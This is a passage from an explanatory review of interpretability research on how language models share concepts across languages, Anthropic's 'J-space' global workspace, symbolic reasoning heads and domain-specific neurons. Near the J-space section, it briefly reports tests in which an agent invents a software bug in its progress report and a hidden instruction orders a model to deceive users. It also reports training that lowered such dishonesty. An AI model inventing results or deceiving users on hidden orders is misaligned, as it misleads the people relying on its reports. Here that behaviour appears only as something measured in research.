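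Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit for every prompt. The antonym features also seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend. The tracing method does not capture this effect, as was also the case for addition.

### Moving a concept between prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) developed a more general test, now known as cross-lingual concept patching. It uses two translation prompts with different input languages, output languages and words to translate. In one example, Llama 2 7B translates "book" from German to Italian in the source prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the target prompt. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt,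 one layer at a time.

When Dumas and colleagues patched any of the first 12 layers, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 it answered "limone", Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 it answered "libro", Italian for "book". The last position therefore receives the output language first and the concept a few layers later. This order may depend on the task, since they note that a study of factual recall found the reverse.

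The result alone doesn't show that the concept is independent of language. The model might represent a German "book" and a French "book" separately and have a translation circuit for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept across several languages. Suppose that the activation for a concept in language $\ell_i$ is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_{\ell_i}$. The average over $k$ languages is then

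$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the concept part but mixes the language parts together. If the model instead needed a specifically German or French version of the concept, it should have difficulty using the average.

They inserted this average at the last token of the word to translate, in a given layer and all later ones. This made the model more likely to give the right Chinese word than a patch from one language pair did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help in this way, so the benefit came from combining languages. The result held in several other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. This shows that the versions of a concept have enough in common for later layers to use their average, though they needn't be identical. The concepts tested were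 simple ones, such as "book" and "lemon", which most languages have a word for.

### How the shared space develops

A model could plausibly learn each language separately at first and merge their concepts later. Körner and colleagues looked for this in 26 checkpoints, or saved versions, of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. In one example, the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace the activations at that word with average activations for "mill" from Spanish–English and Polish–Russian translation prompts. If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", it can use a concept that came from four other languages.

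The experiments covered 256 pairs of concepts, with English, Russian and Chinese as output languages. For most language pairs, patched translations were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or more accurate, even at early checkpoints. There was little sign of a long period in which each language had its own concepts.

Patching helped most when the output was English, which made up half of the training data for most of training. It helped less with Chinese output (about 3–4% of the data) and least with Russian (about 2–3%). A shared concept space can therefore exist early in training while the model is still poor at expressing those concepts in a particular language.

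Translation improved in the last tenth of training, particularly for languages with less data. The new training mix included texts translated between many languages, whereas the earlier translations were mostly to or from English. Körner and colleagues think this helped align the languages, but the share of high-quality text also rose from 9% to 34.4%, so it's hard to isolate the cause.

Their manual check of the answers also complicates the finding that averaging improves translation. The French "avocat" can mean either "avocado" or "attorney". The model translated it as "avocado" without patching and as "attorney", the dataset's answer, with patching. It also copied the French "tour" unchanged into English, but with patching it wrote "tower". Averaging over languages removes meanings that share a word in only one of them, so accuracy can rise without the model becoming better at translation.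 This might also explain part of the gain in the earlier study.

### Grammar

Nouns with direct translations are the easiest case for a shared space. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests grammar instead, in 15 languages and four models with up to about 3 billion parameters. It covers subject-verb agreement ("the man near the cabinet is", "the men near the cabinet are"), agreement between a name and a pronoun ("Mary lied because she"), and sentences such as "I know what she saw", where "what" is the object of "saw".

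For each language and construction, they searched for a single direction in the residual stream that controls the grammatical choice. Let $b$ be the activation for the sentence about one man, $s$ the activation at the same place for the sentence about several men, and $a$ a direction of length 1. The intervention changes $b$ to

$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

This moves $b$ to the position of $s$ along $a$ and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusts $a$ until the intervention makes the model switch from "is" to "are". The researchers then apply the direction learned from English to a pair of Italian sentences, to see whether the model switches from "è" to "sono".

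A learned direction might work for uninteresting reasons, so they included several controls:

- They measured the effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", after the same sentence openings. A direction that specifically controls number shouldn't make the model switch between these.
- They applied each direction to the other two constructions, where it should also have no effect.
- They tried new pairs of words that express the same grammatical distinction, to check that the direction didn't just encode the words from training. They couldn't do this for pronouns, which lack suitable alternatives in many languages.

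For all three constructions, directions learned in one language worked significantly better in other languages than in the first two controls. They also generally worked with the new words. The effect was stronger between languages with more similar grammar, and it extended to languages with different scripts. The languages whose directions worked best in other languages also tended to be the ones where other languages' directions worked best. These languages usually had grammar similar to many of the others, but didn't necessarily have the most training data. This last comparison is tentative because it used one model and only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

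These results show that a distinction such as singular versus plural is represented similarly across languages. They do not show that the same heads and neurons compute it, and the method does not reveal the rest of the mechanism. A direction learned from English might work poorly for Arabic, which has a dual form for exactly two of something.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, found a similar gradient in how models represent language identity. The directions for switching between eight Germanic and Romance languages were largely independent, and the remaining overlap was greater between more similar languages. Adding such a direction changed the models' logits but gave only limited control over the text they generated. Separating representations into a concept part and a language part is therefore an approximation.

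### One circuit in English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, compared whole circuits. They gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the indirect object identification task in English and in Chinese translation, and measured how often each attention head made a large contribution in 50 examples per language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an English past-tense task. Path patching showed that most of the important heads also had the same roles in both languages, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one.

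Researchers found much the same algorithm in GPT-2 Small and in a model trained only on Chinese. These models share no weights, so neither could have benefited from the other's training. Similar circuits can therefore develop in two languages because the task is similar, and finding them doesn't show that one language helped the model learn the other.

A model's circuits for two languages differ where the languages' grammars differ. English usually marks the past tense on the verb, as in "walk" and "walked", while the Chinese verb keeps the same form. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" in both languages. Zeroing three attention heads that copy the verb lowered the correct verb in the model's ranking of next tokens by an average of about 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese.

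Two other heads promote past-tense forms. Zeroing them moved present-tense verbs up about 83 places in the model's English predictions but had little effect on the right answer in Chinese. The last few MLPs showed the clearest difference between the languages. Without them, accuracy at preferring the right English tense fell from 97.4% to 47.4%, about chance. The share of English prompts in which the right verb was the model's top prediction fell from 58.1% to 17.7%. The Chinese share barely changed, from 25.1% to 24.2%, though it had less room to fall because it started lower.

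### Whether the common space is English

Most of these models learned from far more English than any other language, so their common space might really be English. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarizes the evidence for this view, much of which comes from the logit lens. This method applies the model's last matrix to the residual stream in a middle layer to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. When Llama 2 translates from French to Chinese, the English word often appears in the middle layers before the Chinese one. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) also cites behavioral evidence. Models tend to favor English-like constructions in other languages, and earlier research found that reasoning in English gave better results than using the language of the question.

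The logit lens maps every activation to words in the model's vocabulary. A concept vector that belongs to no language will therefore still be closest to some word, often an English one if the model was trained mostly on English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) illustrates this with a model that processes sound clips. Although the clips and prompts were in English, a related readout of the model's middle layers gave Chinese words as the top result 38.5% of the time and English words 52.6%. If the model worked purely in English, there would be no obvious reason for so many Chinese words to appear.

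Training experiments can avoid the limits of these readouts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the share of English in the training data and found that even models trained without English developed the same kind of shared space.

The EuroLLM experiments also count against a purely English concept space. Körner and colleagues tried patches from a task that copied English words. If the shared concepts were English, these patches should have worked best for every output language. They had an early advantage when the output was English, but for Russian and Chinese output, averages from languages other than English worked as well or better.

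The Anthropic researchers concluded that Haiku's middle features seem to be truly multilingual but connect more strongly to English output words than to others. Other languages depend more on additional features that select the output language. English is therefore the default output language, which can explain why English words show up in the middle layers even if the model doesn't translate everything into English first. The strength of this default probably varies with the training data.

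### English facts in Persian

If a model has one concept of Albert Einstein for all languages, you might expect a fact it learned about him in English to be available in every other language. Ordinary tests can't show whether this happens, because the model may have read the same fact in the test language too. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled for this by removing facts from the training data.

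Researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They tested it on 500 facts, such as where Einstein died, by having it choose the right answer from five candidates. The wrong answers were close to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace, so that the model couldn't succeed just by associating a Persian name with Iran.

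The researchers trained the model on several versions of the Persian text. The table separates facts the model got right in English from facts it got wrong:

| Persian training text | Persian accuracy, facts right in English | Persian accuracy, facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences removed, facts kept | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 48.9% | 30.1% |
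| All sentences naming the subject removed | 39.9% | 24.4% |

Removing every sentence that named a subject cut the Persian text by 8.5% and lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 39.9%. Removing nearly as much text at random did no harm, so the drop came from the missing facts, not the smaller amount of text. Random guessing would give 20%, and the model that had seen no Persian scored 27.5%. The 39.9% is well above both, which suggests that some knowledge transferred from English. Most facts that the model knew in English were still unavailable in Persian.

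Even this limited transfer may be overestimated. Some facts are easier to guess than others, and the model may be more likely to get those right in both languages. Oji and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that the English-only model shows almost no gap between the two columns. But that model can barely read Persian, so it might not show a gap even if some facts were easier. A model trained only on the filtered Persian text would be a better control.

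Transfer was greater for subjects that appeared often in English. It was near the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Facts about Persian figures transferred at 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for globally known subjects. However, the model knew only about 24 of the Persian facts in English, so the 25.0% figure is based on about six correct answers.

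A shared concept space does not rule out these failures, because answering in Persian takes several steps. The model has to connect the Persian spelling of a name to the concept it learned in English, retrieve the fact and convert the answer into Persian. Concept patching bypasses the first step by inserting the concept directly. The patching experiments also mostly use ordinary nouns, and in EuroLLM patching failed more often for rarer words. A name that the model has never seen written in Persian script is a much harder case.

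Oji and colleagues restored the names in neutral Persian sentences that revealed none of the facts. Overall Persian accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, perhaps because the sentences were repetitive or taught the model a separate, shallow representation of each name. Connecting a Persian name to an existing concept may require informative sentences about its subject, but those sentences can reveal the tested fact. The version that removed only sentences containing both subject and answer kept many informative sentences, but it probably left clues to the answers in neighboring sentences. For a familiar subject whose tested fact is absent from the Persian text, the rate may therefore lie between 39.9% and 48.9%.

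## A common internal format that many operations read

Concept patching experiments suggest that later layers can use the concept of a book or a lemon whichever language it came from. But in most of those experiments, the model only translated the concepts. A general format would also have to work across operations, so that the model could use the same representation of France to answer questions about its capital and its currency.

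*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's Claude models have such a format, called the J-space. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers looked for representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They took the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and calculated how a small change in it would affect the final residual stream at that position and every later one. The matrix of these derivatives is a Jacobian. Averaging over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text gives one matrix per layer:

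$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates what it contributes to the final residual stream. The model's last matrix, $W_U$, then converts this into a score for each token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. It works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the model represents words differently.

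The averaging matters because the derivative on a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with its use in that prompt. Strengthening the representation of France might mainly raise the logit of "Paris" in a question about capitals and that of "euro" in a question about currencies. Averaged over many unrelated texts, these prompt-specific effects should become small compared with the recurring effect of making the word "France" more likely.

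The lens provides one direction per token, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of these vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of positively weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and its contents are meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

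Those contents often include intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the lens's top number is first 21, then 42 several layers later, and finally 49.

### Swapping one concept for another

A readout alone doesn't show that the model uses what the lens finds. To test this, the researchers exchanged two concepts inside an activation. If $V$ contains the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and $V^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, the swap is

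$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

Here $c$ holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges them, leaving everything else the same. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model normally answers 8, but after the swap it answers 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

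The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model still had to compute the number of legs.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of a concept's representation. They built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the J-space in later layers.

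The most direct test of reuse applied the same swap to prompts about different facts. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about France's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the answer about currency changed to the yuan.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from the 96 trials with months and animals.

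The swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for number words. The second explanation would fit the evidence that other models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. There is strong evidence that the model reads the same representation of a country to answer different questions, but the success rate for other concepts is too low to extend this conclusion to concepts in general yet.

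### What the model can do without it

The same information can be available both in the J-space and in some other form. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text.

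Line length gave a similar result. The model can break lines at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appear in the J-space while it does so. When asked how long a line is, the model does represent the number there. Changing numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. A common format therefore doesn't replace more specialized ones, and an operation the model performs constantly may never use it.

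To see which abilities depend on the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so as not to delete the answer itself. At the strongest setting, the results on a set of fourteen tasks included:

| Little or no effect | Score well below that of the intact, smaller Haiku 4.5 |
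|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions with an unstated intermediate step |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without answer options |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarizing |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies, decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a split between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. However, the tasks on the left all let the model choose from given options or copy from the prompt, while those on the right require it to produce its own words. J-lens vectors are defined as directions that promote words, so removing them might make it harder to produce any word that isn't already in the prompt. Keeping the vectors for the most likely next tokens reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, since the model could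 need other words later in its answer.

Results on grade-school math problems count somewhat against that explanation. The ablation hurt performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, even though writing out the steps means producing more words. The researchers attribute this to written steps reducing the need to keep intermediate results in the J-space.

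### How widely the weights connect to it

If many operations read the J-space, the model's weights should respond strongly to it. The researchers fed single directions into each MLP and compared the size of the outputs with those for random directions. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The output directions of individual neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs no larger than those for random directions.

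A strong response could still come from only a few neurons, so the number of connections matters too. Anthropic reports that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

Some attention heads also specialize in carrying J-space contents from one position to another. The researchers ablated the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this most strongly. At the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked words in the lens's readout remained, compared with 86% after ablating random heads in the same layers. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads seem to help maintain the J-space without being essential for most of the model's predictions.

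*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to respond to the findings. In one, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues point out that the lens selects for vectors with large effects on the output, so finding that these vectors have wide influence is less surprising than it seems. For example, concepts useful for arithmetic and for creative writing could each affect later words through separate mechanisms. Butlin and his colleagues accept that the model has a special set of accessible representations, but they want more evidence that these form a single system.

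### Replication and limits

In another of the essays, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He finds the swaps in multi-step questions especially convincing. But in some of his Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so for those prompts it is harder to rule out that "France" and "Paris" simply have similar vectors. Nanda also doubts that every detail of the J-space will generalize to other models.

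Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. They tried to fix this by deriving vectors for longer words from texts in which the word was about to appear. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, while swapping the vectors for the first token of each name didn't. But the new method sometimes gives the final answer too early, instead of the intermediate step.

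The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't indicate what has eight of what. Some readouts make no sense. The researchers also can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space or explain how information enters it.

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work separately, and we become conscious of something when a shared workspace with limited capacity makes it available to all of them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the J-space an analog of this workspace and the finding a landmark. They also identify several differences:

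- Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections. The J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else.
- The brain's workspace depends on activity that loops back on itself. A transformer processes each token in one pass through its layers, although the text it has already written can influence later passes.
- People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. Many of these describe the same idea, however. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only one or two were present in any single layer.

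Gurnee and colleagues likewise don't claim that Claude has the brain's full architecture, and they found no clearly separate processors. The comparison with the brain is therefore useful mainly for the idea of broadcasting, and the evidence for a shared format has to come from the swaps and ablations.

### Turning tokens into variables

The J-space represents what a concept is, but some reasoning depends only on the role that something plays. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The main task was to continue abstract patterns such as ABA, using arbitrary tokens. They found three types of attention head that act in sequence:

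1. Symbol-abstraction heads compare tokens with one another and represent each by its role. In "cat pen cat", both instances of "cat" become the variable A and "pen" becomes B.
2. Symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict which variable comes next, much as an ordinary induction head predicts the next token.
3. Retrieval heads find the token that this variable stands for in the current example and promote it as the answer.

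The heads that retrieve the answer to ABA patterns in Gemma 2 2B seem to do the last of these jobs.

The two accounts describe opposite kinds of abstraction. The J-lens vector for "France" keeps the content and can be used to answer many questions, while the variable A discards the content and can stand for any token. The Jacobian lens might not detect such a variable, because it may not correspond to any word in the model's vocabulary. Variables could also supply some of the information about relationships that a list of active concepts lacks.

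Yang and colleagues describe a procedure as well as a format, since the same steps apply whatever the tokens are. But all their tasks involve completing patterns or analogies, so it is unclear how much other reasoning uses these heads.

### A shared format without a shared procedure

Operations that share a format can read the same representation, but they may not share a procedure, which would require the same parts of the model to carry them out. For example, a model could read the same vector to answer questions about the capital and currency of France, but use different neurons to find each answer. Nanda makes a related distinction between methods that find a model's variables and methods that find its algorithms, and he places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group.

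Tasks can also share both a representation and a procedure. In Llama-3.1-8B, the result of adding months can replace the result of an ordinary sum, and many of the same neurons compute both. In contrast, the heads that copy words and the heads that copy tokens in Llama-2-7B perform the same kind of operation on different representations. To test whether questions about France's capital and currency share a procedure, researchers could ablate the neurons that look up capitals and see whether the model also gets worse at questions about its currency.

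If training makes a model represent "France" more reliably in the J-space, every operation that reads this representation could improve. But there is no reason to expect better answers about currency if training only improves the lookup of capitals.

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes close to testing transfer through a shared format. They took transcripts of Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, interrupted them with a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the situation. They then tested it without the interruption, having it write progress reports in transcripts where an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training included no examples of honest progress reports.

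After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more active in the J-space before the model began its report. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for such words raised the trained model's score from 0.07 back to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25. The improvement therefore depended on representations that training had made more active, which is better evidence of transfer through reuse than overlap alone would be.

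On a second test, where the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 such vectors raised the trained model's score only to 0.23, and also raised the original model's score to 0.48. Part of the improvement from training may come from other J-lens vectors or from changes outside the J-space. Nanda also notes that other theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training method, so its success only weakly supports the J-space account in particular.

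## Separate neurons for language and different kinds of reasoning

Many operations could read the same representation of France yet rely on separate groups of neurons. Neuroscientists have found that language and several kinds of reasoning engage different networks of regions in the human brain. Researchers have recently looked for a similar division in language models.

### Networks in the human brain

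To find out whether two abilities use the same brain regions, researchers scan people doing each task and compare which regions respond. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results for language. A network in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or think about other people's mental states. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still solve arithmetic problems and play chess.

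Logic, mathematics and code instead engage the multiple-demand network, which responds during many kinds of demanding task. People with more damage to this network tend to score lower on tests of fluid intelligence. It is perhaps the nearest thing in the brain to a general reasoning core, but thinking about what others believe or feel engages a separate theory-of-mind network. Mahowald and colleagues assign physical reasoning, such as judging whether a stack of objects will fall, to the multiple-demand network, while other researchers assign it a network of its own.

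### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for these divisions in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks, which they sorted into four domains according to the brain network that each task should engage:

- Language: grammatical agreement, plurals of invented words, and naming the category that a list of things belongs to.
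- Formal reasoning: arithmetic, logic, and predicting the output of short programs.
- Physical reasoning: for instance, whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning: for instance, how someone feels after losing a competition.

Each example was a pair of prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt. For each task, they selected the neurons that most supported the right answer, up to 0.1% of the model's total (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model).

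The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. This means that tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their selected neurons, and tasks in different domains about 6%. Both indices are far above the 0.05% expected from random selections of this size. So the domains overlap somewhat, but even two tasks in the same domain don't share most of their selected neurons.

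Han and colleagues tested the neurons causally by running the model on one task while altering the neurons they had selected for another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
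|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The last two columns show how many points accuracy dropped after disturbing neurons selected for a task in that domain. Language is the most clearly separate domain. The evidence for separation is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

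The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Eight of the formal tasks are also close variants of one another. Each involves adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three numbers, written in digits or words. But sharing extends beyond these variants. Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code, which engage the same brain network, share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do.

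They also had an algorithm sort the tasks into groups by overlap alone. Its groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. This is good evidence that the domains capture a real pattern. However, the researchers told the algorithm to produce four groups, so the result doesn't show that four is the natural number.

The match with the brain is more tentative. Many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so their assignment to a brain network is a hypothesis. If physical reasoning belongs to the multiple-demand network, the models would differ from the brain in separating it from mathematics.

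Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, while language also had many in the early layers. The same MLP blocks therefore contain neurons for different domains, which helps explain how unrelated tasks can share most of their components but few of their neurons.

### Vocabulary, answers and prompt formats

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so the neurons might reflect only what a prompt is about. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. Groups based on word counts matched the four domains with a score of 0.12, while those based on the meanings of whole sentences matched best, at 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure of similarity. But the effect of domain was only 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with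 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures, so similar meaning probably explains part of the overlap.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It answered both prompts correctly for 77% of the language pairs, but only 3% of the formal pairs, 5% of the physical pairs and 9% of the social pairs. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored below that on the reasoning pairs because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, compared with at least 3.5 in each large model.

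Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern depends on being able to solve the tasks. It does show that the prompts and the method don't produce the pattern in every model. But GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models, and probably represents the meaning of the prompts less well too. A better comparison would be a large model that understands the prompts but can't solve the problems.

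The prompt controls also don't account for differences in the answers. Neurons at the last token help choose the next word, which is a number in arithmetic but an emotion in many social tasks. Prompt format may also matter, since seven of the nine physical tasks show the model two solved examples and ask it to label a third case. These seven tasks could share neurons that help apply a label but don't do any physical reasoning.

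### Beyond the top 0.1%

The separation becomes weaker when the researchers include more neurons:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap expected by chance | Drop within domains | Drop between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
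| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The accuracy drops, again in points, are for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. At 5%, tasks in different domains overlap almost as much as tasks in the same domain, and chance would produce only about a quarter of the overlap between domains. Han and colleagues suggest that the larger selections add neurons that are less specialized and have weaker effects. These could include neurons that help with reasoning of any kind.

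The 16.6-point drop doesn't prove this, because disturbing one neuron in twenty could harm any task. Still, the smallest selections aren't enough to conclude that different domains use almost entirely separate neurons.

The 25.9-point drop may also overstate how much a model needs its top neurons. Swapping in a neuron's activation from the other prompt removes information but also inserts evidence for the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues set the neurons for formal tasks to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on other formal tasks fell by 6.2 points, compared with 8.0 points when they used average activations and 32.9 when they swapped activations. For physical reasoning, the drops were 3.7 points with zeros, 1.8 with averages and 14.9 with swaps. Accuracy still fell more within domains than between them, which supports the finding of specialization. But the model can do most of these tasks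 without the selected neurons, so much of the necessary computation must happen elsewhere.

In one example, the researchers zeroed 5% of the neurons and asked the same model how heat changes a rubber band. Without the language neurons, it reached the right physical conclusions but made grammatical mistakes. Zeroing the physical reasoning neurons instead left its grammar intact but made its conclusions wrong. Neuropsychologists look for this kind of double dissociation in patients, but the example covers only one question.

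### Processing that both prompts need

Attribution patching misses any neuron whose activation is the same on both prompts. With minimal pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", these could include neurons that recognize addition or track intermediate steps in any kind of problem.

Brain studies usually make a different comparison. To find the language network, for example, researchers compare sentences with lists of nonsense words. Any region that helps process sentences in general will stand out, whereas comparing two similar sentences could cancel out its activity. Minimal pairs might also miss a group of neurons equivalent to the multiple-demand network, a set of brain regions that respond across many tasks.

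In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticize an earlier study that applied the brain researchers' comparison to a language model, selecting neurons by how differently they responded to sentences and nonsense words. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so they are likely to show large differences in any comparison. Disabling them can damage the whole model.

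Han and colleagues also leave out attention heads, which provide some of the best evidence of reuse. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the same mover heads copy both names and colors. Two tasks could use the same heads to find the relevant words and bring them to the end of the prompt, then use different MLP neurons to choose an answer. Scoring neurons only at the last token would miss these heads and any shared neurons that processed earlier words.

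### Linguistic form and the use of language

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle included attention heads in their comparison. They extracted circuits from five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the smallest set of edges that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance on each task. Five "formal" tasks tested the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement. Another five "functional" tasks, including naming capital cities and the Matthew-and-Robert task, used language to reason or recall facts.

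They compared the circuits by overlap and by their faithfulness on each other's tasks:

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median faithfulness |
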